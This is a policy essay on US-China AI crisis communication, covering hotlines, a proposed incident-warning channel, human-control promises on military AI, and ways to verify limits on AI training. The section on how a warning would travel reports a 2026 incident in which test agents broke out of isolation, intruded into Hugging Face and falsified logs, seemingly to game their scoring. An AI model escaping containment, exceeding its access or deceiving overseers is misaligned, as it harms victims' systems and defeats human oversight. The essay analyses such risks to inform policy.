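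In February 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up the Defense Telephone Link. To use it, one side requests a call and the other decides whether to accept. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon, the Pentagon requested a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined. Its defence ministry later said that by using force the United States had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation. Even if China had accepted, Wei might not have been able to help much, because he had left the party's Central Military Commission the previous October.

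Diplomats did talk during the balloon episode. On 3 February Beijing expressed regret and said that a civilian weather airship had blown off course. Washington rejected this explanation. American officials later told reporters that wind may have pushed the balloon off its planned route, but they still believed its purpose was spying.

General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, had more success. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack around the presidential election. On 30 October Milley told General Li Zuocheng, chief of the PLA's Joint Staff Department, that no attack was coming. They spoke again on 8 January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol. Milley later testified that on 31 December, before the riot, the Chinese had asked for this second call.

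Most of what is known about the calls comes from Milley and other Americans. But a Chinese military spokesman said publicly on 29 October 2020 that the US defence secretary had denied reports of a planned strike on Chinese-held islands, so Beijing seems to have wanted reassurance. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say whether China would have done anything dangerous without that reassurance.

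Trump accused Milley of treason over the calls when they became public, and in January 2025 the Pentagon took away Milley's security detail and clearance. A future American general might hesitate to make a similar call.

In 1999, 2001 and 2023, Chinese leaders were angry and had little to gain from a quick conversation, while in 2020 they were afraid and wanted information. These few cases suggest, though only weakly, that China is more likely to use a hotline when it needs to know something. They also involved military crises, whereas the closest precedent for an AI channel is a cybercrime hotline that the two governments opened in 2016 under a 2015 agreement. There seems to be no public account of anyone using it in an emergency.

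### Does a hotline encourage risky patrols?

Beijing is suspicious of hotlines, as it is of rules that make American surveillance safer. It worries that the United States might send more patrols near China's coast if a hotline made a collision less likely to escalate. American officials have summarised this objection as a complaint about giving seat belts to speeding drivers. In June 2023 Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, told a conference in Singapore that the best way to avoid accidents was for other countries' warships and aircraft to stay away from China.

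US officials reply that the patrols take place lawfully in international waters and airspace and would continue with or without a hotline, so having one protects the crews on both sides. Austin told the same conference that dialogue was "not a reward".

The Chinese argument had a rough test after August 2022, when China cut off the MMCA talks and most senior military contact for over a year. American surveillance flights near China continued, so refusing to talk doesn't seem to have deterred the United States much, although there might have been more flights if the lines had stayed open.

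The objection is weaker for AI. A Treasury contact in Beijing is unlikely to make American companies test agents more recklessly. China would also probably receive more early warnings than it sent, since American companies build most of the strongest agents. Beijing might still worry that accepting a warning would mean accepting an excuse. The two governments could agree that a warning doesn't settle who is to blame or who pays for the damage.

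### How a warning would travel

A warning about an escaped agent would have to go through six stages, most of them inside one country.

| Stage | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A company notices its agent acting outside the test environment | The agent hides its activity, or the victim notices first |
| Domestic report | The company tells its own government | No law requires a report, or the company delays while its lawyers study the case |
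| Threshold | Officials decide that the other country needs to know | The two governments disagree about what is serious |
| Notification | Technical staff send the time, the systems affected and a way to recognise the agent | Nobody is on duty, or staff must wait for permission |
| Checking | The other side compares the message with its own records | The message contains too little detail, or looks like a trick |
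| Leaders | Staff brief the presidents if the incident is dangerous enough | The presidents hear first from the news or from their generals |

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how badly the first stage can go. OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Nearly 700 of the agents broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs to try to hide it, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

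If the victim had been Chinese, Washington could not have warned Beijing until a week after the attack ended, because nobody in the United States knew whose agents had carried it out. A channel that carries only warnings about a country's own models would have been useless during that week. The two governments also need to be able to use the channel to ask each other questions.

The motive would also have been hard for outsiders to guess. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. A foreign security service that found hundreds of coordinated intruders probably would not consider this explanation first.

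Paul Triolo, who specialises in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Existing deadlines vary widely. Since January 2026, California has given large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows 2 to 15 days depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Chinese cybersecurity rules give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a fairly serious incident. A Chinese power company might therefore report an intruder two weeks before the American developer had to report losing its agent.

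Deadlines are only one of the choices governments have to make. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven dimensions of a reporting system from a literature review, then examines nine case studies. One dimension is whether companies must report events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. These near misses matter a great deal for a warning channel because they leave time to act, but they are also the events companies have the most reason to hide. Another dimension is whether people can report anonymously, which could help an employee whose managers would rather delay.

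The experts VOA interviewed gave quite different thresholds for notifying the other country. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A Hugging Face-style breach in China would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold could produce so many notices that officials stop reading them carefully, while a high one would delay the first message until after people have been hurt. The two governments could handle this by sending a routine notice for unauthorised access and making an urgent call when an agent reaches a hospital, a power grid or a military network.

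Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that leaders in both countries should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. For lesser incidents, it may be better not to involve the presidents for the first few hours, since they would have to react publicly to information that engineers had not yet checked.

### An American agent in a Chinese power company

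Suppose that an American company loses control of an agent during a test, and the agent enters the network of a power company in eastern China. It does not switch anything off. (The case is invented, but the timing below follows the Hugging Face breach.)

Without a channel, Chinese investigators would find an intruder and perhaps trace it to rented servers in the United States. They could plausibly conclude that the US government was preparing to disrupt Chinese infrastructure in a war. American officials have said since 2023 that Chinese state hackers have broken into American infrastructure for this purpose, and the PLA would expect the United States to do the same. Beijing would ask the American embassy for an explanation, and the embassy, knowing nothing, would probably deny any involvement. If this happened during a dispute over Taiwan, Chinese commanders might treat the intrusion as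 preparation for an attack and put forces on alert, or break into American networks in return. A week later the American company would discover the truth, but by then it would sound to Beijing like a cover story.

With a warning channel, the outcome depends heavily on how soon the company notices what its agent is doing. If it notices within an hour, it can stop the agent and tell the government, and by that evening technical staff in Washington could send Beijing the times of the activity and the traces to look for. Chinese engineers could compare these with their own logs and confirm that the activity had stopped when the Americans said it would.

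If the company notices nothing, a Chinese duty officer could ask whether the intruder was American. An honest American officer would have to say that nobody knew yet and the government was checking with every large developer. That answer isn't very reassuring, but it is much better than a denial that later turns out to be false. Asking the companies could also help the government find the source days earlier than waiting for one to come forward.

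A government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to claim it was an accident. How much a call should reassure Beijing depends on how likely an attacker would be to make the same call. Suppose Chinese analysts start with a 40 per cent chance that an intrusion is deliberate. They expect Washington to call after 80 per cent of real accidents, and to make a false call during 40 per cent of deliberate attacks. Out of 100 intrusions, 48 would be accidents followed by a call and 16 would be attacks followed by a call. A call would lower the analysts' estimate of the chance of an attack from 40 per cent to 25 per cent (16 out of 64). If they thought Washington was as likely to call during an attack as after an accident, a call would not change their estimate.

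If the Americans also stop the agent at a time agreed with Beijing, and the analysts think an attacker would do this in only 10 per cent of cases, the chance of an attack falls to about 8 per cent, with the other numbers unchanged. Stopping the agent is more convincing than an apology because a real attacker would have to give up the access it had gained. But the attacker might shut down one visible agent and leave another hidden, so the Chinese would still have to search the network. The channel could give them a reason to wait for the results before retaliating.

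Comparing records would also mean sharing sensitive information. The Chinese would have to reveal which parts of the power network the agent had reached, which would help anyone planning an attack. The Americans might have to disclose a software flaw that their own power companies had not yet fixed. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that its durability depends on how well it protects sensitive information. The first message could include only the times, the traces and whether the agent has stopped. Technical details would follow only if they are needed to remove the agent.

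### What Godek and Elmgren would build

Much of this would be easier if the people at each end had worked together before, as they would in the standing dialogue that Godek and Elmgren propose. Officials would agree on definitions and notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. They would also routinely exchange information about risks, incidents and each country's rules.

Routine exchanges may matter most in an emergency. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have exchanged notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed at all hours. Most of the messages are routine, so staff get constant practice with the system and can more easily recognise an unusual message. If an AI channel carried only emergency warnings, it might go unused for a year, and a warning might then not get through because the person who handled the channel had changed jobs.

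Godek and Elmgren's proposal divides responsibilities in a way that could cause trouble. Existing defence channels, including the MMCA and the Defense Telephone Link, would be adapted for military AI in the physical world, while cybersecurity subgroups would cover both military and civilian matters. An AI agent that spread from a power company to a nearby air base might concern several groups at once. Each country would need a single duty desk that accepts every message and passes it on. The Defense Telephone Link would also need a new rule about answering calls, since China could still decline one, as it did in 2023.

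The plan is harder to carry out in the opposite case, when a Chinese company's agent enters an American hospital's network. Beijing would have to volunteer embarrassing news, and a warning could expose the company to American sanctions, particularly if it had trained the agent on smuggled chips. Washington could promise not to punish a company on the basis of a warning, but Congress might not agree.

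Experts told VOA that an initial exchange about recent incidents and safety practices could show that both governments were serious about keeping the channel open. The Hugging Face breach would be a good first case, because much about it is already public and no Chinese company was involved. The two duty desks could run a drill based on the breach, but with a Chinese victim, and time how long each desk took to answer.

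## What promises are worth when neither side can check them

A drill can show whether the two sides' duty officers answer each other, but the two governments have also made promises about their own armed forces that no drill can test. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen two years later, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not act alone in major military operations. Neither government can inspect the other's command systems to check whether it is keeping these promises.

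### What the presidents agreed

Each government published its own account of the Lima promise, but the two presidents did not sign a document containing it. The White House statement, which Asia Financial quoted, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and to develop military AI prudently. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) uses almost the same words on nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The promise has no legal force and came with no inspections.

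The Shenzhen understanding has a much weaker status. According to VOA, it appeared in no written statement after the talks. The public knows of it because Bessent said on television the next day that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted Xinhua's account of the same meeting, in which Xi called on both countries to "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". That sentence does not mention armed forces, and Xi had used nearly the same phrase about AI in general at the White House in September, according to the Los Angeles Times. The two accounts are compatible, but a Chinese official could honestly deny that Xi had promised anything about military operations.

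Trump's own remarks do not clarify the understanding. He spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference, according to Frudd (2026) in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. When NBC asked what the minimum limits on AI would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, as 張 (2026) reported in *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會*.

The leaders could agree on a text that day when they wanted one. After Trump and Xi met with Putin, all three governments published similar versions of a four-point declaration, according to Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. It covered United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war, but not AI, possibly because Russia was not part of the AI understanding. Trump and Xi could still have published their own sentence on AI, as their governments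 did for the incident channel in September.

### How much control is human control?

Bessent's word "involved" is weaker than "control". An officer who presses a button when a screen prompts him is involved in the decision, even if he has no way to judge it. Suppose a hypothetical system recommends 60 strikes an hour and one officer must decide whether to approve each one, which gives him a minute per strike. If 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, he will see three mistakes an hour, and he has little chance of spotting them if his only information comes from that system.

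Something like this happened in March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators found that the army had trained the soldiers to react quickly and trust the system. Petrov also had very little time in 1983, but he knew enough about what a real attack should look like to doubt his screen.

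Militaries are now building systems that leave people even less time to decide. *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (News Times, 2026) reports that American officials said in 2026 that AI was helping them choose targets in the war in Iran, and that China paraded drones in 2025 that it had designed to fly autonomously beside fighter jets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its opponents. He expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on the machine's recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions people must make.

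The two countries also started from different definitions of autonomous weapons. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. In 2018 China told a United Nations meeting that a weapon should count as an unacceptable autonomous weapon only if, among other things, people could not stop it once it had started. A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would not count. Each government could therefore claim to keep the Shenzhen promise even with weapons that the other would call autonomous.

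A military decision also has several stages, and a machine can shape the outcome well before anyone gives an order.

| Stage | What AI might do | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 (Bessent's version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sort radar and satellite signals and report a launch | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Assessment | Judge whether the attack is real and who began it | Not covered | Unclear |
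| Options | Rank the possible responses | Not covered | Unclear |
| Order | Choose a response and authorise it | Covered, for nuclear weapons | Covered, for "major" operations |
| Execution | Guide weapons and pick targets after launch | Unclear | A person must be involved at the start, but perhaps not afterwards |

Both promises are clearest about the order to use nuclear weapons, but a false alarm does most of its damage before that order is given. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, so a president might have only a few minutes to decide. If software has wrongly reported an attack, rated it as almost certainly real and listed retaliation as the first option, the president can keep the Lima promise and still start a nuclear war by mistake.

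The United States had already gone further on its own. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy review promised to keep a person in the loop for the president's decision and for actions critical to informing it and carrying it out. Asking Beijing to match that wording would be a modest next step. If Beijing agreed, the promise would extend to the stages where AI seems most likely to be used. It is hard to say how much AI is already used there. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks the world's arsenals, describes the use of AI in nuclear command systems as an area of growing uncertainty.

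### Did either side give anything up?

The Lima promise arguably changed nothing. The United States already had its 2022 policy. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, and crews would have to fit them to missiles before a launch, so an automatic trigger would be of little use. If both sides would have acted the same way without the promise, their compliance would also be poor evidence that either would keep a harder one.

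But a promise that doesn't restrain a country when it is made may do so later. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards a posture in which it would launch missiles from silos after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Chinese leaders would then have minutes instead of hours to decide, and some officers would probably want to rely more on software. The Lima sentence could then restrain them, which it did not do in 2024.

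Both armed forces have strong reasons to let machines act alone, so the Shenzhen promise would demand more of them if it had a settled meaning. In a war over Taiwan, each side would jam the other's radio links, and a drone that lost contact with its operator would have to act without human control or abandon its mission. Frudd reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. The word "major" leaves plenty of room for autonomous weapons, since a thousand small strikes could each fall below the threshold. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

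Supporters of these promises mostly see them as statements officials can use in internal debates and in talks with the other side. A PLA engineer who thinks a system gives a machine too much authority could cite Xi's words against it. An American officer meeting Chinese counterparts could ask what they think "human control" requires at the assessment stage. This argument is good for the Lima statement, which has a Chinese text, but it barely works for the Shenzhen promise, which only Americans have described, so no Chinese officer can safely quote it.

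The history of another sentence partly supports both views. Reagan and Gorbachev declared in November 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Mint credits the declaration with helping create the conditions for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1991 START treaty. But Gorbachev wanted to cut Soviet military spending, and he might well have signed both treaties without it. The five main nuclear powers, including China, repeated the sentence in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine less than eight weeks later and soon began making nuclear threats. The declaration seems to have helped only when leaders already wanted to go further.

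### What inspectors would need to see

Promises about nuclear forces are the easiest of the three kinds to check, because missiles, silos and submarines are large and take years to build. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, combined satellite surveillance with regular data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

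New START's method of limiting only deployed warheads would work poorly for China. The treaty allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 each, counting those on missiles or at bomber bases. SIPRI estimates that China has only about 34 deployed, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026), so China could deploy 45 times as many and stay under the same limit. To verify a cap that also covered stored warheads, inspectors would have to enter storage sites with instruments that confirm an object is a warhead without revealing how it works. Scientists have tested such instruments, but no treaty has used them.

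Inspections are also more dangerous for the smaller force. China has built about 320 silos in three desert fields and had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of them, according to a draft Pentagon report seen by Reuters and described in Avaz's *Kina gradi nuklearnu silu bez presedana, raspoređuje više od 100 raketa*. An attacker who doesn't know which silos are full has to aim at all of them, and an accurate inspection report could remove that protection by showing which ones are loaded.

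Large training runs are harder to check than missiles but easier than military software. Biden's old reporting rule set a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A run of that size would therefore occupy 30,000 chips for about three months and draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as a small town. Such a site would be difficult to hide from satellites and electricity records. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold becomes less useful over time.

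Military software has almost none of these physical traces. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and the difference may be a setting that a technician can change in seconds. The host can show an inspector one version of the software while keeping another on a different machine. Even with the real program, the inspector would struggle to predict how a machine learning system will behave in untested situations. A complete inspection would also reveal how to defeat the weapon, so any military would have good reason to refuse one.

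Records of past decisions could provide a partial check. Each side could log who approved a strike, what that person saw and how long the decision took. Every day it would give the other side a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents. After a serious incident, it could disclose the relevant page, which would no longer match the fingerprint if someone had altered it. This would not expose a weapon that was missing from the log, or prove that the person who approved the strike had thought carefully. It might still help one government convince the other that a person, rather than a software fault, had ordered an attack or stopped one.

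### Could anyone check a limit on training?

Those who want to cap AI development need a way to tell what another country's chips are doing without seeing the model itself. Researchers have proposed several methods, but most are far from ready.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Where the large data centres are | In use | Does not show what the chips are doing |
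| Timed location checks | Whether a chip is roughly where its owner says | Nvidia has optional software | Needs the owner's cooperation |
| Training records and partial re-runs | Whether a declared run stayed within a limit | Small research tests | Misses undeclared chips |
| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Whether the chips are working together on one large run | Early research | Hard to make tamper-proof |
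| Limits built into chips | Chips refuse work that nobody has approved | Designs | Existing chips would stay in use for years |
| Interviews and protected whistleblowers | What engineers know | Needs no new technology | Engineers may fear prison |

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply comes back within a thousandth of a second, the chip cannot be more than 150 kilometres away, because light covers only 300 kilometres in that time and the signal makes a round trip. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software of this kind for customers who want it. Location checks could help catch smugglers, but a chip in a permitted place may still be used to train a forbidden model.

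Training records would show more. Under a scheme that the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep a full record of the training. Inspectors would then take three steps:

1. They would pick chips at random from a declared list and read the stored fingerprints.
2. They would ask the developer to match each fingerprint to a training run that it had declared.
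3. They would repeat a few short stretches of the run to check that the record was genuine.

If a company used 1 per cent of its chips for a secret run, inspectors would need to check only 300 of its chips at random to have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one used in the run. But this assumes that every chip is on the inspectors' list. Moonshot has been accused of training Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand, which suggests that chips can easily go untracked. Repeating part of a run also means handling the developer's data and code, so it would have to happen in a sealed facility that both governments trust.

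Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025 and concluded that states could eventually check compliance by combining several largely independent methods. They warned that nobody had yet built or seriously tested some of the technology needed. A register of large data centres could probably start within a year if both governments wanted one. A cap that could withstand determined cheating would take much longer. Amodei's doubt that anyone could check a full pause looks justified for now. His "speed limit" on AI that improves AI might be harder still to check, because such research can consist of thousands of small experiments that look like ordinary work.

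The rivalry between the two countries also makes chips that report on their owners harder to accept. Since January 2026, American rules have required some chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing, which has increased Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors, according to Fudan University. China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged backdoors. American officials would have the same worry about Chinese chips. A separate monitoring device designed by both countries might be easier to accept. Each side could choose two devices at random from a batch, install one and take the other apart to look for hidden functions.

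### China's warheads and its terms for talks

The Pentagon estimates that China's nuclear stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s by the end of 2024, El Cronista reported. Outside estimates for 2023 ranged from about 410 warheads in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to more than 500 at the Pentagon. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and Russia about 4,400.

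The Pentagon still expects China to pass 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030, although it said in its latest report that production had slowed in 2024. SIPRI estimates that China added only about 20 warheads in 2025, for a total of roughly 620. China would have to add 95 a year to reach 1,000 by the start of 2030, or 76 a year to reach it by the end, which is about four to five times as many as it added in 2025. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, expects faster growth because the Pentagon has often underestimated China. That record is a reason for caution about the slowdown, and one slow year is too little to show that China has changed its plans.

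Specialists disagree about why China's nuclear arsenal is growing. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that since the 1960s its size has followed the leaders' view of their main adversary, once the Soviet Union and now the United States. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, thinks the main reason is that Beijing came to believe that looking weak was inviting American pressure, according to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*. He adds that many senior Chinese officials and experts know little about the strategy, so even well-connected visitors to Beijing may not learn the reason for the buildup.

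The disagreement affects what Washington could offer. If China is responding to particular American weapons, limiting those weapons might slow its buildup. In May 2026 Beijing and Moscow warned that Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system, would have "serious negative consequences for international security", the South China Morning Post reported in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses clear threat*. A defence that could stop a few dozen missiles would matter much more to China than to Russia. But if Beijing mostly wants Washington to treat it with more caution, a deal on interceptors would not be enough.

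China's formal position has hardly changed. It says the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it accepts any limit, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Moscow wants Britain and France included. Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) reports that Trump proposed a three-way cap on warheads in Beijing in May and said Xi had given him "a very positive response". After Shenzhen he was less hopeful, telling Reuters it was hard for any country with 4,000 weapons to give up half, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump dampens hopes of nuclear arms deal with Russia and China* (2026). The draft Pentagon report likewise found no Chinese willingness to negotiate. China's embassy in Washington replied that the country keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires.

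The Shenzhen declaration committed all three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable. Since China suspended its last nuclear talks with Washington after a single round, a date for the first meeting would be worth more than another statement of principle. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, said the summit could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*.

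Advance notice of missile tests would be a sensible subject for a first agreement. Washington and Moscow agreed to exchange such notices in 1988, and China and Russia did the same in 2009, but Washington and Beijing have no standing agreement of this kind. Satellites that detect the heat of a launch would quickly show whether either side had broken one, so neither would have to let inspectors into its silos or computers.

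## Contacts between scientists and companies: risk reduced or capability leaked?

Scientists often start work on a shared danger well before their governments are ready to negotiate. In June 1993, six Americans spent four days in Beijing discussing a ban on nuclear tests with Chinese weapons experts, according to NRDC's *The Comprehensive Test Ban*. NRDC, the environmental group that sponsored the Americans, had no power to promise China anything. China was still testing bombs and did not sign the ban until September 1996, two months after its last test. The visit probably had little to do with that decision, but it let people who understood the technical problems discuss them while official positions were far apart.

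In Track 2 talks like these, a participant can suggest an idea and drop it if the other side objects, without either country having conceded anything. Participants also have time for detailed work that ministers skip. Since 2019 Brookings and the Tsinghua centre CISS have run a series on AI and international security, and have compiled a glossary of how each side understands the main AI terms. The glossary seems useful, given how much confusion *anquan* and "human control" cause. The series also outlasted the break in military talks after August 2022.

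Such talks depend on the governments more than they appear to. Chinese professors usually need approval to travel, so Beijing can stop them from attending. In March 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets.

### Five meetings of AI scientists

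The best-known series of meetings on catastrophic AI risk is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua started it with two Western computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* gives signatories and summaries for the first four meetings. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the text from the London meeting.

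| Meeting | Some of those who took part | What the statement asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | The four founders | Coordinated research and rules, with a third of AI research budgets going to safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton; the head of Zhipu AI; ByteDance's head of research | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
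| Venice, September 2024 | Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Tang Jie of Zhipu AI | Emergency agreements between countries, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Hinton; an Anthropic researcher; a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun | Safety checks before and after release, and red lines that others can verify |
| London, April 2026 | The four founders | Joint work against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

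The statements have become more practical. In London the scientists warned that, within a year, people with very few resources would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states used to have. They wanted governments and developers to agree on a "legal compact" setting the levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. They did not say what those levels should be, which would be the hardest part to negotiate.

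The company leaders signed as individuals, so their signatures carry less weight than they seem to. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) says that Chinese companies, like American ones, are now working on AI that improves AI. This does not clearly break the Beijing red line, which allows self-improvement with human approval, but the red line does not seem to have discouraged the research either.

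### Did any of it reach policy?

IDAIS participants have reached senior people. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). That account comes from the organisers, and officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything. In July 2025, Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member, met Hinton and other guests of the city's AI conference, TMTPost reported.

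Several Chinese texts later used similar ideas. Six months after the Beijing meeting, TC260's first safety framework described an AI that copies itself and seeks power. In July 2026 Xi spoke of "loss of control", a phrase that DigiChina considered new for him. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many such statements, though its title suggests that it leaves out less encouraging ones. TC260's experts could also have learned about these dangers from published research rather than from IDAIS.

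The evidence that foreign contacts shaped an institution is somewhat better. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced China's AI safety association back to a small group of Chinese scientists who began worrying in the late 2010s and whose efforts developed as they joined international discussions. At the association's first big public session, in July 2025, the head of a major state-linked think tank warned about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, according to *Special Edition*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. The newsletter also reported that Zheng Nanning, who had lectured the Politburo that April, warned of losing control of AI that improves itself, so his background in self-driving vehicles is a poor guide to what he told the leaders.

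The London statement shows how hard it is to prove influence. It called on the United States and China to cooperate against non-state actors, and a month later Bessent announced that the two governments would do so. But Anthropic had disclosed Mythos in early April, and the scientists and the officials were probably both reacting to that. A government text that credited a meeting, or an official who described using its draft, would be much stronger evidence, but neither seems to exist for IDAIS.

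The Brookings series may have had more effect. Its participants had discussed AI and nuclear weapons before Biden and Xi promised in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. But the United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in 2022, so American officials already had wording to propose.

The scientists who attend may also give foreigners a misleading picture of China. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers mostly worry about political and social harms and consider runaway self-improvement a long way off. An American who met only IDAIS signatories would probably overestimate how much Beijing would give up to prevent it.

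### Private meetings and company promises

Other series are less public or include more countries. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment convenes Track 2 talks, according to Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Singapore brings together researchers from many countries to agree on what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes secure testing facilities and ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI among its priorities.

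Companies have also met Chinese experts. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had sent people to two private meetings in Geneva the year before. Accusations of copying have since made such meetings harder to arrange. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* listed the absence of private companies among the weaknesses of the official talks. Their absence matters because companies would be the first to know about most AI accidents.

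In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a domestic industry alliance with government backing. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and disclose more about safety. Two people with senior roles in the alliance signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai seven months later. They could carry ideas from the scientists to the companies, though the companies made these commitments before the statement was signed.

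These promises are hard to enforce. Zhipu AI and the other companies that signed the Seoul commitments were supposed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, but Zhipu missed the deadline. DeepSeek signed the Chinese commitments a month before it released R1 with almost no safety results.

### What can leak

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes proliferation as one of two ways that talks about AI can do harm. Proliferation means spreading knowledge of how to build systems with offensive or dual-use abilities. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the higher-rated ones, makes a model easier to control but also more useful. A researcher who explained a better version of this method to a rival could reduce the risk of an accident but also help the rival build a more effective weapon.

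The other is unintended capabilities disclosure, in which a participant reveals, against a government's wishes, how advanced its country's systems are. Someone may do this deliberately to build trust, or accidentally while discussing research priorities. A rival could then attack a weak point, plan around a strength, or act more boldly because it is less uncertain about those systems. Guest and Williams are unsure whether disclosure would also speed up an AI race, since formal models of such races give conflicting results.

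They sort topics within each subject, and the dangerous part is usually unpublished detail.

| Subject | Safer to discuss | Riskier to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice | Lessons from assessing risks before release | How an audit worked, if that reveals a model's design or training data |
| National rules | Whether one regulator works better than several | Which dangers are most urgent, judging by unreleased models |
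| Limiting the spread of AI | When researchers should hold back a paper | How a company protects its model weights |
| Accidents | Published studies of models that deceive | Failures seen only in secret systems |
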